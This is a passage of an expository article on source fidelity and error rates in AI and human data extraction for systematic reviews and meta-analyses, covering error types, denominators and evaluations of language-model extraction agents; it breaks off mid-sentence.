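# Source fidelity of AI data extraction in systematic reviews

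## What data extraction involves and what it means to be faithful to a source

A systematic review finds, appraises and combines all the research on a question, using a method set in advance. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of several studies into one estimate. Pooling requires first recording specified facts and results from each study in a structured table, a step called data extraction or data abstraction. *Collecting data* (2022), a set of training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that produces reviews of health care, lists it as the sixth of ten steps in a review. It comes after reviewers decide which studies are eligible and before they assess risk of bias or analyse results. People used to do nearly all data extraction by hand, but AI agents now do much of it.

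Each cell of the table is a data item, such as deaths in the control arm at 12 months. *Methodological Standards for Conducting High-Quality Systematic Reviews* (De Cassai, Dost and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual contents: who ran the study and how, the participants, the treatments and comparators, the outcomes with their time points, the results, and the funding. Extraction forms tend to be long. In *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (2016), Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues built forms for four reviews of randomised trials, with a median of 121 data items per article (range 71 to 176).

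Only some of these items are used in the meta-analysis. For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the reviewers need the number of people analysed and the number who died in each arm of each trial. Software turns these four numbers into a risk ratio (the risk in the treated arm divided by the risk in the control arm) and then averages the ratios across trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An error in any of the four numbers therefore affects the average. *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions* describes a meta-analysis of hospital admissions for heart failure in which the reviewers had entered one trial's event counts with the arms reversed. The published pooled risk ratio was 0.73. Correcting the counts raised it to 0.78 and raised I², the share of the variation between trials that goes beyond chance, from 0 to 46%. The treatment still looked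 beneficial, but the trials' results looked less consistent.

Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024) point out in Chapter 5 of the *Cochrane Handbook for Systematic Reviews of Interventions* that peer reviewers and editors rarely catch such mistakes. Li et al. ask for forms whose data "faithfully represent the source". What faithful representation requires depends on the data item.

### One trial report and its form

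In an invented trial of home exercise after a hip fracture, the investigators randomised 200 people, 100 to exercise and 100 to usual care. They report that 8 of 96 people in the exercise arm and 14 of 98 in the usual-care arm had died by 12 months; they lost track of the other six. In the exercise arm, 81 people took a walking test, with a mean speed of 0.82 metres per second (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.86). Staff assigned people to arms "using sealed envelopes". The article contains nothing about falls.

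| Data item (exercise arm) | Basis in the article | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths at 12 months | "8 of 96" | 8 | Printed |
| People analysed for death | "8 of 96" | 96 | Printed |
| Standard deviation of walking speed | Confidence interval and number tested | 0.18 | Derived |
| Risk of bias from the allocation method | "using sealed envelopes" | Some concerns | Judged |
| Number of people who fell | None | Not reported | Not reported |

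The extractor only has to copy a printed value, but still has to pick the right one. The article also gives 100 for the exercise arm, which is the wrong number to enter for the people analysed.

The standard deviation is a derived value, calculated from numbers the investigators reported. A 95% confidence interval for a mean is about 3.92 standard errors wide, and a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. So the standard deviation is √81 × (0.86 − 0.78) / 3.92, or 0.18. Li and colleagues recommend collecting results in the format the investigators used and converting them afterwards, keeping reported numbers clearly separate from calculated ones.

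Risk of bias is a judged value, because someone has to classify or interpret what the source reports. The phrase "sealed envelopes" does not specify whether staff could see through the envelopes or open them out of order, and two careful readers might grade it differently. The Handbook advises recording the quotation behind the judgement, so that a later reader can at least see the text it was based on.

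The right entry for falls is "not reported" rather than zero, because participants may have suffered a harm that the article doesn't mention. Li and colleagues advise against any question that an extractor could leave blank, because a blank may mean either that the article lacks the information or that nobody looked for it. They also recommend asking what the article reports rather than what happened in the study. An extractor can answer "Did the article report that the participants were masked?" from the document, but may not be able to answer "Were participants masked?"

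### How an extraction agent fills in the form

An extraction agent uses a language model to read or search a paper and fill in data items, and may use tools or other models to check them. Research groups published several in 2026. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description, of a system that extracts 133 items from reports of prostate cancer trials. Each item has a written definition that specifies the statistic, population, arm, time point and unit. The agent relies almost entirely on this definition to identify which of several plausible numbers the reviewers want.

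Extraction begins with parsing, which converts the PDF into a form a model can use. EviSearch produces a search index, an image of every page, and page-by-page text with labels for text, tables and figures. Parsing errors can carry through to every later step. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis* (2024), Konet, Thomas and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten articles through a third-party PDF plug-in, and it got 68.8% of data items right. Most of the errors came from the plug-in. When they pasted in selected passages instead, GPT-4 got every item right. Current models read PDFs far better than that plug-in did, but the experiment shows that parsing can cause errors that might be blamed on the model.

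Next the agent has to find the evidence. It can take in the whole document or retrieve only the passages that look relevant, as the open-source pipeline in *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) does. Cost is one reason to retrieve. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), separate agents search the publications for treatments, subgroups and endpoints, and the extracting agent receives only the clips that match the cell it is filling. It therefore cannot use a passage the search missed. EviSearch runs both kinds of agent side by side. The agent with the whole document can better judge whether an outcome appears anywhere, while the search agent works from text alone and cannot find a value that appears only in a figure.

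The agent then fills in the form. EviSearch handles at most 15 items at a time and returns either a value or "NR" (not reported) for each. Each value comes with a page number and a supporting quotation, which is the passage, table cell or figure label that the agent cites for it. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also attaches a source to every extracted value.

Checking and reconciling come last, and the designs differ most at this stage. The system with separate agents for treatments and endpoints proposes values, re-reads the PDF to correct them, and flags those with low or medium confidence for a person to review, typically no more than 10% of the total. EviSearch uses a third agent, which extracts every item independently before it receives the other two agents' answers, then compares all three and selects one. A grounding check tests whether the supporting quotation exists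 in the source and contains or supports the value. EviSearch instead has a separate verifier that reads the cited page, produces its own answer, and only then compares that answer with the proposed value. If the verifier cannot reproduce a value, the system keeps it, marks it and sends it to a reviewer.

### Source fidelity

Source fidelity means that each recorded value is either what the source reports for that data item or derived from it by a stated rule. Recording 100 as the number of people analysed is unfaithful because the article reports that number for a different item. The derived value of 0.18 is faithful even though it does not appear in the article, as long as the extractor records the formula.

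"The source" also needs to be defined. Reviewers count studies, not articles, and one trial may have a journal paper, a conference abstract and a registry entry that disagree. The Handbook tells reviewers to decide in the protocol which report takes priority, and even which section does when an abstract and a table conflict. Without such a decision, two extractors can enter different numbers that each match a different report or section.

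A faithful extraction can still be wrong, because the paper itself may contain errors. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* examined 127 articles included in 40 systematic reviews and found published corrections for 24 of them (19%). The corrections covered 38 errors, six of them major. In one case, the investigators had labelled standard errors as standard deviations. An agent that copied those figures would have extracted them faithfully, but the meta-analysis would have treated the trial as much more precise than it was. Cochrane requires a search for errata and retractions. This is a separate task from extraction, and checking against the original PDF cannot replace it.

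A faithful extraction can also be incomplete. A table with 60 correct entries and 40 blanks contains no unfaithful values, but a reviewer could do little with it. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, found that the data extracted by three models from 2024 and 2025 was mostly correct, but that the models left out a lot.

Agreement with another extractor is easier to measure than fidelity, but the two are different. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared human-only extraction with extraction by a model plus a human check, on 9,341 data items from 63 studies. The two methods agreed on 77.2% of items. Measured against a reference standard, the set of values that the investigators treated as correct, human-only extraction was 89.0% accurate and the model with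 a human check was 91.0% accurate. The two error rates add up to 20.0%, but the methods disagreed on 22.8% of items. If all the percentages have the same base, then on at least 2.8% of items the two entries differed and both counted as correct. Differences in wording or detail could explain this, as could legitimate differences in which numbers were chosen. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* separates errors from "differences of selection", where reviewers take different but defensible numbers from one paper. Two extractors can also agree on a wrong number if they misread an ambiguous table in the same way.

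The reference standard is also somebody's extraction, so it can contain errors. Ahuja and colleagues audited theirs and found that 0.8% of its values contradicted the page they cited. Gartlehner, in *AI data extraction*, a set of slides on an earlier test, reports 21 minor errors in 160 human-extracted reference items. One was a standard deviation of 1.1 that should have been 11.1. So when an agent disagrees with the reference, the error is usually but not always the agent's.

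### Kinds of error

Most extraction errors are of four kinds, which the hip fracture trial can illustrate. Entering 14 deaths for the exercise arm is an error of the first kind, a wrong value. Marking the deaths "not reported" or leaving the cell empty is an omission. Entering three falls is an invented value, since nothing in the article supports any number. Grading the allocation "low risk" when the review's rules require more than sealed envelopes is a wrong classification.

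Studies have no standard scheme for classifying extraction errors, as Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*. They classify errors as missing, incorrect, fabricated or other, and "incorrect" includes values from the wrong population, time point, treatment group or analysis set. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* has six categories, among them misinterpretation and over-inclusion. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, a 2026 study of GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro 3, most errors were partly correct entries, such as a median without its range. Whether that counts as an omission or a correct value depends on whether the range has its own cell.

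Studies also differ in what they count as an error, so the same table would score worse under a stricter rule. Saldanha and colleagues planned to count any discrepancy from their answer key. Oami and colleagues scored a descriptive entry as free of error if about 80% or more of its information was right.

### Three denominators

An error rate also needs a denominator, and researchers use at least three: data items, studies and meta-analyses. Audits of human extraction differ in which they use. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) describes one audit that counted deviations in individual outcomes, another that counted meta-analyses with an error in at least one of two sampled trials, and a third that counted whole reviews.

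A hypothetical review includes five meta-analyses and covers 10 trials, with 100 data items extracted from each trial. The finished table contains 12 mistakes, seven in descriptive items such as funding or number of centres and five in outcome data. In one version, the mistakes are spread across six trials and affect four of the meta-analyses. In the other, all 12 come from a single badly parsed PDF, whose results are used in two meta-analyses.

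| Denominator | Mistakes scattered | Mistakes in one trial |
|---|---|---|
| Per data item | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Per study, at least one mistake | 6 of 10 (60%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Per meta-analysis, at least one mistake | 4 of 5 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

In the scattered case, an agent's developer could truthfully advertise 98.8% accuracy even though four in five of the meta-analyses contain an error.

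The gap grows with the length of the form. If each item had an independent chance p of being wrong, a study with n items would have a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of containing at least one error. At p = 1.2% and the 121 items of the median form in Saldanha and colleagues' trial, that chance is 77%. At the same error rate, a meta-analysis of ten trials, which draws on 40 counts, would have a 38% chance of containing an error. Real errors are probably not independent, because a misread table header corrupts a whole column at once. Such clustering lowers the per-study figure for the same per-item error rate.

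## How often human extractors make errors and what the errors change

People make errors in the first draft of an extraction table. A checker corrects some of these errors, and the rest end up in the published review. Anyone judging an extraction agent needs the error rates for both first drafts and published reviews, because the agent's raw output is comparable to a first draft, and the final table that a team pools is comparable to a published one.

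Rice, Roussi and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and Type of Errors in Data Extraction Within Systematic Literature Reviews*, counted first-draft errors in eight reviews at their own company, using checking sheets that covered 96,675 data items. The extractors had missed relevant data in 8.23% of items, entered a wrong value in 2.26% and put a right value in the wrong column in 0.49%, so about 11% of items were missing or wrong. Checkers found at least one error in 59% of the papers. They could see the extractors' entries and probably missed some errors, so the real rates may be higher. Human-only extraction in the comparison by Gartlehner and colleagues also had an error rate of 11%, though under different scoring rules.

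Horton and colleagues (2010) found higher error rates, with medians of about 25% among extractors at every level of experience, according to the summary by Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality*.

### Errors in published reviews

According to *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2022), Jones and colleagues (2005) checked 34 Cochrane reviews and found extraction errors in 20 (59%). Mathes and colleagues, describing the same audit, put the share at half and give the number of reviews as 42 in one place and 34 in another.

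Gøtzsche and colleagues (2007) randomly selected two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses that used the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two arms' means divided by the standard deviation. Two people independently extracted the data again. In 17 of the 27 meta-analyses (63%), at least one of the two trials had an error.

Mathes and colleagues searched for research of this kind at the end of 2016 and found six studies, only four of which measured how often errors occur. The error rate they highlight, up to 50%, is the share of Jones's reviews that contained an error, not the share of data items.

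### The audit of adverse-event reviews

Xu and colleagues examined 201 reviews that dealt only with adverse events, meaning harms during treatment. Each review reported the four counts needed to analyze a yes-or-no outcome for every trial. Four of the researchers divided the reviews among themselves and looked up the trials in journal articles, supplementary files, the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and company websites. Two of them then rechecked the work, which covered 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trials in total.

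Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the data for 1,762 trials (17.0%). At least one such trial appeared in 554 of the meta-analyses (66.8%) and in 171 of the reviews (85.1%), although 83% of the reviews reported using two extractors. In a typical affected meta-analysis, about a fifth of the trials had a problem. The researchers sorted the problems into five types.

| Type | Trials | What happened | Example |
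|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 867 (49.2%) | Reviewers entered a wrong number, through a typo, a miscalculation or a value from another outcome | 482 people with heart failure instead of 68; the 482 had stopped treatment because of toxicity |
| Ambiguous | 526 (29.9%) | The outcome's definition is unclear, no source contains the numbers, and the reviewers do not explain them | 9 and 17 people with heart failure, from a trial that reported only a total of 14 cardiac events |
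| Zero assumption | 221 (12.5%) | The trial does not report the outcome, and reviewers entered zero events | No severe infections in either arm of a trial that reported nothing fitting that description |
| Misidentification | 115 (6.5%) | Reviewers left out an eligible trial, included an ineligible one or counted one twice | Two articles about the same trial, entered as two trials in a meta-analysis of rash |
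| Mismatching | 33 (1.9%) | Reviewers entered the right numbers for the wrong arms | Arms of 55 and 53 people recorded as 53 and 55 |

The 17.0% figure therefore combines different kinds of problem. Numerical and mismatching errors, where the right number can be found in the source, affected 900 trials (8.7% of the total). Another 747 trials (7.2%) had ambiguous or zero-assumption errors, where the researchers could not trace the values to any source. Some of these values may be right, for instance if the reviewers used a calculation they didn't describe, but they still fail the test of source fidelity. Entering zero falls for the hip fracture trial would be a zero-assumption error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that misidentification is strictly a mistake in choosing studies.

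The 8.7% also gives a rough error rate per data item. Each trial contributes four counts, so if each of the 900 trials with errors had one wrong count, 2.2% of all counts would be wrong. The rate would be higher if some trials had several. Rice and colleagues found a similar rate in first drafts, where 2.26% of values were wrong, but the material was different and the match may be a coincidence.

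Xu and colleagues could not check 318 trials and counted them as correct, which slightly lowers the error rates they report. Their own extractors had error rates of 0.5% to 5.4% before the rechecking. They found problems in 19.9% of trials in reviews of drugs, compared with 8.9% in reviews of surgery, devices and other treatments. They suggest that a drug harm such as liver toxicity is harder to define than a surgical harm such as bleeding during an operation.

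### Errors and defensible choices

Carroll, Scope and Kaltenthaler were reviewing total versus partial hip replacement after a fracture, a question on which two other groups had published reviews. In *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, they compared the other groups' counts with their own for three outcomes, usually 24 numbers per outcome. They distinguished errors from differences of selection, where reviewers chose different numbers but each was defensible. Depending on the outcome and the review, errors accounted for 8% to 17% of the numbers and differences of selection for 8% to 42%.

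In one error, a group assigned the sizes of two trial arms to the wrong arms. Because the trial reported its results only as percentages, every event count the group calculated from those sizes was wrong too. The differences in selection look more like disagreements about meaning. In one trial, six people with a partial replacement needed it revised, but three of them were still waiting for the operation. One group recorded three revisions and the other two recorded six. Neither number is an error unless the review has a rule on whether to count planned operations.

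The line between a selection and an error isn't always clear. One group used deaths at six months as deaths at one year. Carroll and colleagues class this as a questionable selection, but a stricter auditor would have called it an error.

A more recent study also found more disagreements over which result to extract than errors. Hamilton, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses*, chose ten well-reported reviews. Two experienced reviewers, who knew the published methods but not the results, extracted the data for the first meta-analysis in each. They found 27 discrepancies in the 40 study reports that both they and the original reviewers had extracted. Nine were trivial differences between software packages, and seven came from reading values off graphs. Another seven arose because the review did not say which result to take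 when a study reported several. Three were errors by the original reviewers, and one remained unexplained.

People disagree even more when the outcome is a score on a scale. Tendal and colleagues (2009) asked experienced methodologists and PhD students to extract the same trials for ten meta-analyses. Any two of them arrived at standardised mean differences within 0.1 of each other for only 53% of the trials. Some made errors, but they also chose different time points, scales and control groups.

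More careful reading would have prevented three of the 27 discrepancies in Hamilton's study, and a written selection rule would have prevented seven. Such a rule would also help an AI agent when the definition of a data item doesn't specify the time point.

### Why published rates differ so widely

Much of the variation in error rates comes from differences in the unit counted. Xu and colleagues' rates range from 17% to 85%, depending on whether the unit is a trial, a meta-analysis or a review. Rice and colleagues' rates range from 11% of items to 59% of papers.

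Researchers also compare error rates that have different denominators. Hamilton and colleagues describe their reviewer error rate of 11% (3 of 27 discrepancies) as consistent with the 17% in the adverse-event audit, but the 11% is a share of disagreements and the 17% is a share of trials. Three errors in 40 reports would affect at most 7.5% of reports, which is closer to the 8.7% of trials for which Xu and colleagues could identify the correct number. Three errors are too few to support a firmer comparison.

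Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. Mathes and colleagues report Carroll's results as error rates of 8% to 42%, but the upper end of that range consists of differences in selection. By Carroll's own classification, errors never exceeded 17%.

In some fields, errors are also harder to identify because reviewers record so little of what they did. Pollo, Lagisz and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of meta-analyses in ecology and evolution*, re-extracted 5,703 effect sizes from 246 studies used in 41 meta-analyses of animals' sexual signals. On average, the original reviewers had missed 16% of the relevant effect sizes in papers they had used. Many of the values they did record were close in size to the re-extracted values but had the opposite sign. None of the 41 meta-analyses gave the page, table or figure that a value came from, so Pollo and colleagues had to match values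 by their descriptions, and they do not claim that their own values are correct.

Alsalti, Hussey and colleagues (2026), in *A Verification Report of Three Meta‐Analyses in Transcranial Direct‐Current Stimulation—Motor Learning Research*, had the same trouble with three meta-analyses of mild electrical brain stimulation. Following the published methods, they could match only 16 of 47 effect sizes to within 0.05. They did not select the meta-analyses systematically, so this proportion can't be generalized to the field. For most of the effect sizes they could not match, they could not tell whether the reviewers had made an error or a choice they did not report. An AI agent that attaches a supporting quotation to every value would let a checker tell the two apart more often.

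### When errors change the pooled result

Pooling rarely introduces errors into a meta-analysis. Nguyen, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility of meta-analytic results in systematic reviews of interventions*, tried to rerun 121 meta-analyses using numbers that the reviews printed or their authors supplied. In 104, the estimate and the width of its confidence interval were within 10% of the original, while ten lacked usable data. No result changed in a way that would alter its interpretation. But the researchers did not check the numbers against the trials, so a meta-analysis of wrong numbers could still have been reproduced.

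Early evidence on extraction errors was also fairly reassuring. Jones and colleagues found that every data-handling error changed a pooled result but none changed a review's conclusions. However, Mathes and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues gave no figures for this.

Averaging explains part of it. A meta-analysis of risk ratios averages their logarithms, so if a trial carries a share *s* of the weight, an error of *e* in its log ratio moves the pooled log ratio by *s* × *e*. Suppose a mistake turns one trial's risk ratio from 2 into 1. If that trial carries a tenth of the weight, the pooled ratio falls by 7%. If it carries half the weight, the pooled ratio falls by 29%. (This leaves out the change in weight that the mistake would also cause.)

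Rare events weaken this protection. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each arm, two deaths in the treated arm and one in the control arm. Recording only one of the two treated-arm deaths lowers the risk ratio from 2 to 1. If 40 and 20 people had died, the ratio would also have been 2, but missing one death in the treated arm would have lowered it only to 1.95. A trial with three deaths normally carries little weight in a meta-analysis. When the harm is rare, though, every trial may have so few events that the others cannot outweigh the mistake.

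Xu and colleagues corrected the data in 288 faulty meta-analyses and pooled them again. The pooled estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). It changed direction in 10 (3.5%), and its statistical significance changed in 19 (6.6%), with ten results gaining significance and nine losing it. Large changes were more common in meta-analyses with more than one type of error.

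All 288 meta-analyses contained an error, so the rates for meta-analyses in general are presumably lower. The researchers excluded nearly half of the 554 faulty meta-analyses (266) because they contained ambiguous errors and nobody could determine the correct counts, so the effect of those errors is unknown.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the reassuring findings come from continuous outcomes, such as weight or walking speed. But with these outcomes, extractors confuse the standard error with the standard deviation, a mistake that *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists among the most common statistical errors in meta-analyses. In the hip fracture trial, where 81 people took the walking test, an extractor who entered the standard error as the standard deviation would record 0.02 instead of 0.18. With the same mistake in a similar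 control arm, a difference of 0.05 metres per second would become a standardised mean difference of 2.5 instead of 0.28.

If the reviewers pool raw differences instead, the mistake does not change the difference but can make the trial's weight up to 81 times too large, so averaging across trials does not protect against it.

The size of the result often reveals this kind of mistake. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined the 20 most cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research and traced 60% of standardised mean differences above 3.0 to this confusion.

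Errors in extracting continuous outcomes can lead to wrong conclusions. Gøtzsche and colleagues also checked the pooled results of ten meta-analyses with a faulty trial, and seven were off by more than 0.1. Alsalti and colleagues note that two of the meta-analyses in that audit changed in significance and that one was later retracted. The change was more drastic for a meta-analysis of school programmes against childhood obesity, which had reported that the programmes lowered body mass index by 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.47). In *Unreliable Findings Due to Miscalculations and Errors*, critics extracted the data again and got a reduction of 0.04, with an interval that included no effect, although they also dropped one study. *Correcting calculation and data errors reveals that the original conclusions were incorrect* describes a similar outcome for a meta-analysis of obesity drugs.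 Critics tend to pick meta-analyses that already look wrong, so these cases don't show how often extraction errors change conclusions.

Broader samples give a range of estimates, but most of them mix extraction errors with other problems. Ford and colleagues (2010) repeated 16 meta-analyses of drugs for irritable bowel syndrome, and statistical significance reversed in four, according to Hamilton and colleagues. Ford and colleagues had corrected 80 extraction errors, but had also added 22 trials the reviewers had missed and removed 35 that should not have been included. When Pollo and colleagues substituted their re-extracted values and added the missing data and studies, the interpretation changed in 5 of 41 meta-analyses. For most of the 41, they had re-extracted only some of the studies. When they restricted 15 of the meta-analyses to re-extracted studies, the interpretation changed in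 three.

Hamilton and colleagues replicated the results of ten reviews. Even after they corrected their own mistakes, five of their results differed from the originals by more than 10%. None of the ten changed direction or statistical significance, but with so small a sample, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 28%.

Choosing between defensible numbers can matter as much as making an error. For revision operations at the longest follow-up in the three hip-replacement reviews, Carroll and colleagues' own data gave a risk ratio of 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.64), while one of the other groups' data gave 0.47 (0.22 to 1.01), an interval that includes no difference. Both errors and choices contributed to that gap, although Carroll and colleagues describe the differences between the reviews as small. Hamilton and colleagues changed two meta-analyses without correcting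 any errors. In one, they left out results they had estimated from survival curves with too little detail, and the pooled result was no longer statistically significant. In the other, they added a trial whose mean and standard deviation they had to estimate from a median and range, and the pooled effect changed direction.

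## Measuring an agent's errors against human practice

Published human error rates differ too widely to serve as a benchmark for an agent. A fair comparison has people and the agent extract the same data items from the same studies and scores both by the same rules.

### Setting up a test

The easiest reference standard to obtain is the extraction table of a finished review, but it contains whatever errors the reviewers left in it. A better one comes from comparing two independent extractions and resolving their differences by going back to the papers. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 trials in child health, describes one way to do this. One team extracts and verifies the data by hand. In the other team, one person prompts the model and a second person verifies its output. A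 senior researcher outside both teams then compares the two tables and, wherever they differ, reads the trial report and decides which answer is right.

The adjudicator shouldn't know which table came from the model. Models tend to explain their choices, and a remark like "mean age was not available, therefore I provided median age" reveals which table is the model's, so the verifier has to remove such remarks without removing the data. The researchers also count an error and any errors that follow from it as one mistake. For example, an extractor who picks the wrong primary outcome will also get its time point and estimate wrong.

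The adjudicator doesn't examine items on which the teams agree, so if both teams make the same mistake, nobody sees it. Checking a random sample of the agreed items would give some idea of how often that happens.

A tester should calculate three measures separately for each kind of data item. Accuracy is the share of all items for which the agent made the right entry, including a correct "not reported". Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of items reported in the source for which the agent entered the right value. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of entered values that are right.

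| | Study characteristics | Outcome numbers | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items on the form | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Items the papers report | 540 | 300 | 840 |
| Right values | 524 | 240 | 764 |
| Wrong values | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| Omissions | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Invented values | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| Sensitivity | 97.0% | 80.0% | 91.0% |
| Positive predictive value | 98.7% | 93.0% | 96.8% |

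The agent's overall accuracy was 92%, but the meta-analysis uses the outcome numbers, and the agent omitted 15% of those that the papers reported.

Researchers calculate positive predictive value in different ways. In the Sonnet 4.6 protocol, a wrong value counts as a missed one, and only a value for something the source doesn't report counts as a false positive. Under that rule, the agent's positive predictive value for outcome numbers would be 98.8% (240 of 243) instead of 93.0%.

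None of these measures accounts for how much an error matters. Gartlehner (2025), in *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, gives a scale that several groups now use in some form. A major error could lead to wrong conclusions if left uncorrected, a minor error may or may not affect the interpretation, and an inconsequential difference most likely would not. Adjudicators have to judge which category each difference belongs in, so they need to be blinded for this step as well.

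### AI with a human check against people alone

Gartlehner and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human data extraction on 63 studies from six reviews then under way. In the AI-assisted arm, Claude produced the first draft. Blinded adjudicators compared the entries from the two arms and consulted the article wherever the entries differed. If the human extraction was wrong, they corrected the reference standard, which the preprint, *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model*, calls "enhanced human data extraction".

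The breakdown by type of error and the times for each arm come from Gartlehner's slides. The percentages other than sensitivity and positive predictive value are shares of all 9,341 data items.

| | AI with human check | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Missed data | 5.5% | 6.5% |
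| Data in the wrong place | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Wrong calculation | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Invented data | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Median time per study | 84 minutes | 125 minutes |

The AI-assisted arm made about 190 fewer errors, but only about 20 fewer major ones. Omissions were the most common error in both arms.

The study gives good grounds for thinking that the AI-assisted method was no worse than the traditional one in these reviews. The evidence that it was better is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy (90.4% to 91.6%, and 88.3% to 89.6%) don't overlap, but their width is what one would get by treating all 9,341 items as independent. Errors cluster within studies, and seven studies in a single review of behavioural counselling supplied 3,265 of the items. With an average of *m* items per study and a correlation of ρ between items in the same study, the variance grows by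 a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here *m* is 148, so even a correlation of 0.05 would widen the interval from ±0.6 to ±1.7 percentage points, and the two intervals would overlap. (Both arms worked on the same studies, which makes the difference between them somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest.)

The positive predictive values are also easy to misread. The 99.2% for the AI-assisted arm probably reflects the narrower rule, under which only invented values are false positives. Misplaced, miscalculated and invented data together made up 3.3% of all items in that arm, so at least 3.3% of the values the team entered were wrong, and the positive predictive value by the usual definition was at most 96.7%.

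Both error rates leave out mistakes that the two arms shared. If 1% of the items the arms agreed on were wrong, each error rate would be about 0.8 percentage points higher.

The time saving also varied between reviews. In the review of nerve blocks for pain after heart and chest surgery, the median time was 85 minutes with AI and 60 without.

The most important limit is that Gartlehner and colleagues tested a combined workflow, in which a person checked Claude's draft. The 9.0% error rate is what remained after that check, so it doesn't measure the errors in the draft. The checker either missed or introduced the roughly 75 invented items. The models were Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which Anthropic has since replaced. A current model might produce a better draft, but a reviewer who sees fewer errors might also check less carefully, so the result may not hold for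 a new model.

Two randomised trials address narrower questions. *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction* (Peng, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to randomly assign one participant to AI extraction for every two assigned to human double extraction. Participants in the AI group check the AI's output themselves. Both groups extract only event counts and group sizes, and the primary outcome is the percentage they get right. The ten trial reports come from a database of extraction errors in sleep medicine reviews, so they may be harder than average. Peng and colleagues planned to publish the results in 2026.

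The makers of Elicit, a commercial tool for systematic reviews, refer to the other trial, a randomised noninferiority trial of the tool's extraction. A noninferiority trial tests whether the tool's error rate exceeds the human rate by more than a margin fixed in advance, so the result means little without the margin. The company's announcement gives a rate of hallucination (invented content) but neither the margin nor a rate of omission. The omission rate matters because a tool can keep its hallucination rate low by leaving difficult cells empty.

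### Models working alone

Early tests suggested that models had more trouble finding the right passage than reading it. In *Performance of two large language models for data extraction in evidence synthesis*, Claude 2 got 96.3% of items right from whole PDFs and 98.7% from passages that the researchers had selected. GPT-4 did poorly with a PDF plug-in but got every item right from selected passages. The test covered only ten articles from one review. In a similar test that also found 96.3% accuracy, Gartlehner lists six errors in 160 items, four of them omissions.

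Omissions were also the most common error in the benchmark that Li and colleagues built from 58 trials in six published meta-analyses on high blood pressure, diabetes and orthopaedics. They gave the full articles to Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini, first with a generic prompt and later with prompts tailored to each meta-analysis. Each range below runs from the worst model to the best.

| Kind of data | Sensitivity, generic prompt | Sensitivity, tailored prompt | Positive predictive value, tailored prompt |
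|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical results | 21–45% | 38–76% | 81–95% |
| Risk-of-bias items | 70–76% | 73–78% | 86–95% |
| Study information | 52–75% | 76–84% | 75–89% |

Across all the experiments, 87.8% of the errors were missing data and 10.3% were wrong values, such as a control group of 32 people instead of 17.

The generic prompt asked for relevant outcomes without naming them, whereas the tailored prompts listed the outcomes that the meta-analysis used. So the models probably left out some data under the generic prompt because they had to guess which outcomes the reviewers wanted. Naming the outcomes raised sensitivity by an average of 14.8 points. Combining all three models' answers added 5.9 points, and asking each model to review its own work added only 1.8.

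When the task is to collect passages of text, a model can also leave out much of what a person would record. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a human reviewer took 206 relevant excerpts from ten sources, while the model returned 26 with one set of instructions and 47 with another.

Leading models from 2026 are much better at finding numbers. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) tested seven of them on 18 articles about how strongly calcium binds to troponin, a protein in heart muscle. The models were asked to report two binding constants and five experimental details for each measurement. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of all items right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 91.4% and Opus 4.7 90.6%. On the binding constants alone, these three averaged 97.1%. But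 across all seven models, only 80.7% of answers correctly identified which preparation of the protein the scientists had used.

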